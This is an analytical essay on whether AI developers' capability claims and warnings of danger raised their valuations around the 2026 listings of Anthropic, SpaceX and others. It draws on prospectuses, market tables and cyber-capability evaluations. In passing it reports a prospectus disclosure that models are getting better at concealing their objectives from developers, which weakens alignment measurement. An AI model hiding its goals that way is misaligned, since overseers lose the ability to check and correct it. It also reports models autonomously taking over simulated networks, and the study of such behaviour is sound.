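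Market conditions gave Anthropic reason to list sooner. Axios thought it could list as early as mid-August, and investors that summer expected a valuation of $2 trillion. It published its S-1 on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026), when technology shares were already falling, and by the time it set a price, the Nasdaq 100 was 13% below its peak. Selling the same shares at a $2 trillion valuation would have raised about $28 billion more. A company trying to list at the height of public excitement would not have chosen November, though Anthropic may have been unable to finish its paperwork sooner, and nobody could be sure in August that prices would fall.

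OpenAI had still not published a prospectus in early December, and its listing is now expected in the first half of 2027. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply. The remark was odd because OpenAI was struggling to fill its own $20 billion round. It may be true of shares that investors can resell the next day, but OpenAI's shares can't be resold that quickly.

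### Labels against revenue

If capability labels determined what investors pay, the companies with the strongest labels should have the highest prices.

| Company | Listing | Capability language used with investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | January 2026 | AGI | About $6.5 billion at the IPO price |
| MiniMax | January 2026 | AGI | About $6.5 billion at the IPO price |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | AI, with a $28.5 trillion market | $1.77 trillion at the IPO price |
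| Anthropic | November 2026 | "Advanced AI" that speeds up its own development | $1.49 trillion at the IPO price |
| OpenAI | Expected in early 2027 | AGI and superintelligence | $1.25 trillion sought privately |

In the 2026 listings, stronger capability claims did not go with higher valuations. The two companies marketed most directly as AGI developers had by far the lowest valuations, and Anthropic, which avoids the term, raised the most. The comparison proves little beyond this, because the companies also differ in size and country.

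Anthropic's rise between May and November is more useful, because the company's language changed little in that time. Its valuation rose 54%, or about 43% if the November figure includes the cash from the new shares. Investors in the May round could already see most of the second quarter, and revenue grew 47% from that quarter to the next. Sales growth alone can therefore explain roughly the whole increase, but it can't explain the valuation in May. At the IPO price investors were still paying 22 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, which makes sense only if they expected much more growth, and those expectations depended on how capable its models would become.

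OpenAI is the opposite case, since its label became stronger but its price did not rise accordingly. According to a September headline on the technology site Sify, shown alongside Bordoloi's *Anthropic $30 Trillion Value for AI* (2026), OpenAI was declaring the start of the AGI era with GPT-6 Astra. The announcement may have helped, but OpenAI still had to cut the target valuation it set that month.

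SpaceX is the best evidence that investors paid a premium for AI claims. Its IPO valuation was more than 90 times its annual revenue, while Anthropic's was a little over 40 times its revenue for the previous year, even though Anthropic was growing faster than SpaceX as a whole plausibly could. SpaceX had spent the spring presenting itself as an AI company, so some of that difference could be a premium for the claim. But investors could also have been paying for a rocket business with few competitors, or for Musk, whose companies have had high valuations in businesses unrelated to AI.

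## Whether warnings of danger work as advertising

Developers also describe their systems as dangerous, and some critics think this raises a valuation as effectively as the word "superintelligence" could. A system that could end the world would have to be extremely capable, so a warning about one is also a claim about capability. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that customers will trust software to handle their emails if it is powerful enough to wipe out civilization.

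Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, used the term "criti-hype" for a similar pattern, in which critics of technology can spread a company's inflated claims by treating them as a threat. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies the term to warnings from inside the industry. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, says companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the publicity such warnings get. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says disaster stories also impress investors.

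Alberto Toscano's *The Superintelligence Racket*, published in the magazine In These Times, links warnings of danger to power as well as publicity. He borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea of a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it. He also cites critics who think the leading developers want fear of catastrophe to produce regulations that hold back their rivals.

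Warnings of danger could work as advertising even if the people giving them are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Jacobin accepts that both men mean what they say. Serazio thinks such warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

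### People with nothing to sell

Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticize it, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

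This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell shares. Someone who believed in 2013 that AI would become immensely powerful had reason both to fear it and to start a company. Their warnings may still affect share prices, because investors can respond to a warning whatever the speaker's motive.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused hype or investment. They think ChatGPT probably attracted the money and the resulting boom made people worry. That fits the timing, but they reasoned about the effect without measuring it. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's campaign group.

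### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the most useful case because the danger was specific enough for outsiders to check. Anthropic said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company described the model in a 244-page document but announced no plans to sell it commercially. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could fix their software first. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and published a price list.

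Holding a model back, like Safe Superintelligence's refusal to sell products, proves little on its own. But a developer that was bluffing would probably not have given the model to Google, Microsoft and the British government's testers.

Those testers largely confirmed the claim. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also took over a simulated company network from start to finish, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts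 a month later.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US companies that had early access to the model with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic excludes. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the others. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. Disclosures depend partly on what a company decides to publish, but Mosk found no sign that the extra flaws were less serious. Anthropic's warning about hacking was therefore accurate rather than hype.

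On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The quick reversal would make sense if Anthropic had limited access as a sales tactic, but also if it had wanted to give defenders a head start. Fable 5 did come with new safeguards against hacking.

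### How investors responded to Mythos

Shares in security companies fell when news of Mythos leaked in March and again after the April announcement. They had also fallen in February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, an ordinary product that scans code for flaws. The figures in the table come from Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026), AllMind's *Cybersecurity stocks plunge as Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’ leak sparks AI fear* and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

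| Event | Dates of the fall | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler | SentinelOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of Claude Code Security | February 20–24 | −17% | −8.6% | −11% | −6% |
| Leak about Mythos | March 27 | −7% | −6% | −4.5% | About −3% |
| Mythos announcement (April 7) | April 9 | −7.5% | −3.9% | −11.4% | −5.4% |

The February figures cover several days and the others only one, so they are not directly comparable. Still, an ordinary product launch was enough to cause a steep fall. Investors seem to have worried that Anthropic's software would take these companies' customers, a worry that required no talk of catastrophe.

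Investors soon changed their minds. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that in May CrowdStrike's shares rose 64% and Palo Alto's 57%, each company's best month ever. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that an analyst had suggested as early as March that Mythos might increase the need for security. *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (Shah, S and Singh, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive describing "a deluge" of inquiries after Project Glasswing began.

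This is the best evidence that a warning about AI can bring in customers, but many of them went to companies other than the one that gave it. Tilly's racketeer sells the protection himself, whereas Anthropic sold only some of it, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto clearly benefited.

Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in late May. Its annualized revenue had risen from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion, according to Particle News. Revenue growth that fast could support a much higher valuation even if there had been no warning of danger, and the improvement in capability that prompted the warning probably helped attract customers.

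### Two weeks in June

*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes two weeks in which both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast to control, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to list. The order of events makes this poor evidence that the warnings were meant to raise the price of the companies' shares, although the combination looks bad. Anthropic published its paper, "When AI builds itself", in early June, after closing its $65 billion funding round, and the public could not buy its shares for another five months. Its June 1 notice of the filing (Anthropic, 2026) contained no claims about its technology.

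A warning in June could still have shaped what buyers thought in November. But companies that often publish warnings and release models will sometimes do both around the time of a filing by chance. A more informative test would count each developer's warnings before, during and after its funding rounds, much as Boyuan Li did for talk about AI before share sales. If the warnings were promotion, they should cluster around the rounds.

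### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic's prospectus spent 93 of its 335 pages on risk factors, while SpaceX's spent 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Much of that length comes from ordinary legal caution, though Toscano cites the 93 pages in arguing that the industry is a racket. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that did not warn of human extinction.

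The law also explains much of the content. A company can be liable for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, so Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have omitted the subject. Legal duty does not explain why Amodei gave the estimate, though he had been worried long before he had shares to sell.

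Many of the warnings would make poor advertisements. Anthropic told investors that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The ability to hide objectives from a developer is impressive, but few businesses would want to buy a model that has it.

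The founders' letter in the same filing comes closer to what Toscano describes, because it makes the danger part of the reason to invest. No rule required the founders to write that building AI means harnessing "cognition itself", or that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

Professional investors and financial journalists seem to have treated the possibility of catastrophe mainly as a problem. In Lauricella's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst at the data company PitchBook discusses rogue models alongside local opposition to data centers as risks Anthropic faces. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) calls the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and includes a parody of the prospectus.

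Anthropic's models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests before Jones complained on October 8 that none of the industry's alarms had come true. The prospectus also disclosed this episode. Extinction, however, remains a forecast, and no test can confirm it the way the AI Security Institute confirmed the claims about hacking.

### The calls to slow down

Soon after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", that is, to coordinate to slow AI progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics called the proposal regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Toscano quotes the journalist Steve Howell, who thought Amodei wanted the leading developers to form a cartel.

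David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said the laboratories should slow down without asking for anything in return, and should face liability for faulty products instead of a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also thought the fears were becoming "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

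In November Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It included outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Sacks then attacked a proposal to set the threshold for safety rules at 10²⁵ FLOPs, or calculations used in training. He argued that the rules would burden smaller developers, since the leading models use about 100 times that amount, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

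A company that wanted to hold back its rivals would prefer a low threshold, because a threshold of 10²⁷ would restrict only the leading companies. A low threshold could also be sensible if smaller models become dangerous as training methods improve.

The waiting period fits the capture theory less well. It would apply first to whichever company was closest to automating its own research, and competitors could catch up while that company waited. Anthropic would probably be among the first to have to wait. Parekh reports that the company already runs a 14-day version internally. That goes a short way toward meeting Sacks's demand to slow down without getting anything in return.

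Many people who share Anthropic's fears do not trust the company. On November 18, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers objected to Anthropic warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

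If every claim of danger worked as advertising, this statement should also have helped the IPO. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price the next day. Heffernan (2026), in *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*, mentions that jump alongside Amodei's 2024 remark that too much "talking your book", or promoting what you own, is bad for the soul. But first-day gains are common in IPOs, so the jump is not evidence that either the critics' warning or Amodei's own raised the price.

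### What a warning could be worth

Suppose, as before, that investors see a 2% chance of a developer becoming worth $20 trillion, which contributes $400 billion to its valuation. A warning then convinces them that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The contribution falls to 2% × 90% × $20 trillion, or $360 billion. The warning benefits the developer only if it also raises the estimated chance of building superintelligence from 2% to more than 2.22%. If investors think the chance of extinction is 25%, the estimate must rise above 2.67%.

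*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) uses a formal model to show that extinction risk partly offsets the extra value of AI shares, because the outcomes with enormous growth are also the most dangerous. However, an investor choosing between shares and bonds might reasonably ignore extinction, since it would make both worthless. For that investor, any increase in expected capability is purely a gain, so a frightening warning could be quite profitable.

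There is little evidence from prices on whether warnings of danger raise a developer's valuation. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares more exposed to news about AI risks earn different returns. Of four kinds of risk, only misinformation had a reliable effect, of about half a percentage point a month. The study measures investors' reward for bearing a risk, not the effect of a developer's warning on its own valuation, and its articles end in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both private.

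Researchers can now compare how Anthropic's shares move after a warning without a new model and after a new model without a warning. If the shares rose after warnings alone, that would support the advertising argument. It would not show Anthropic's motive, because the same warning should move the price equally whether it was sincere or cynical.

A company's willingness to lose business is better evidence of its motives than its warnings are. A company that warned of danger only to sell its products should have softened its position when it began losing customers over it. Anthropic instead refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. This suggests that its leaders are sincere about at least some dangers. But they also kept building more powerful models and sold shares in the company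 at a record IPO, so they have profited from the technology they warn about.
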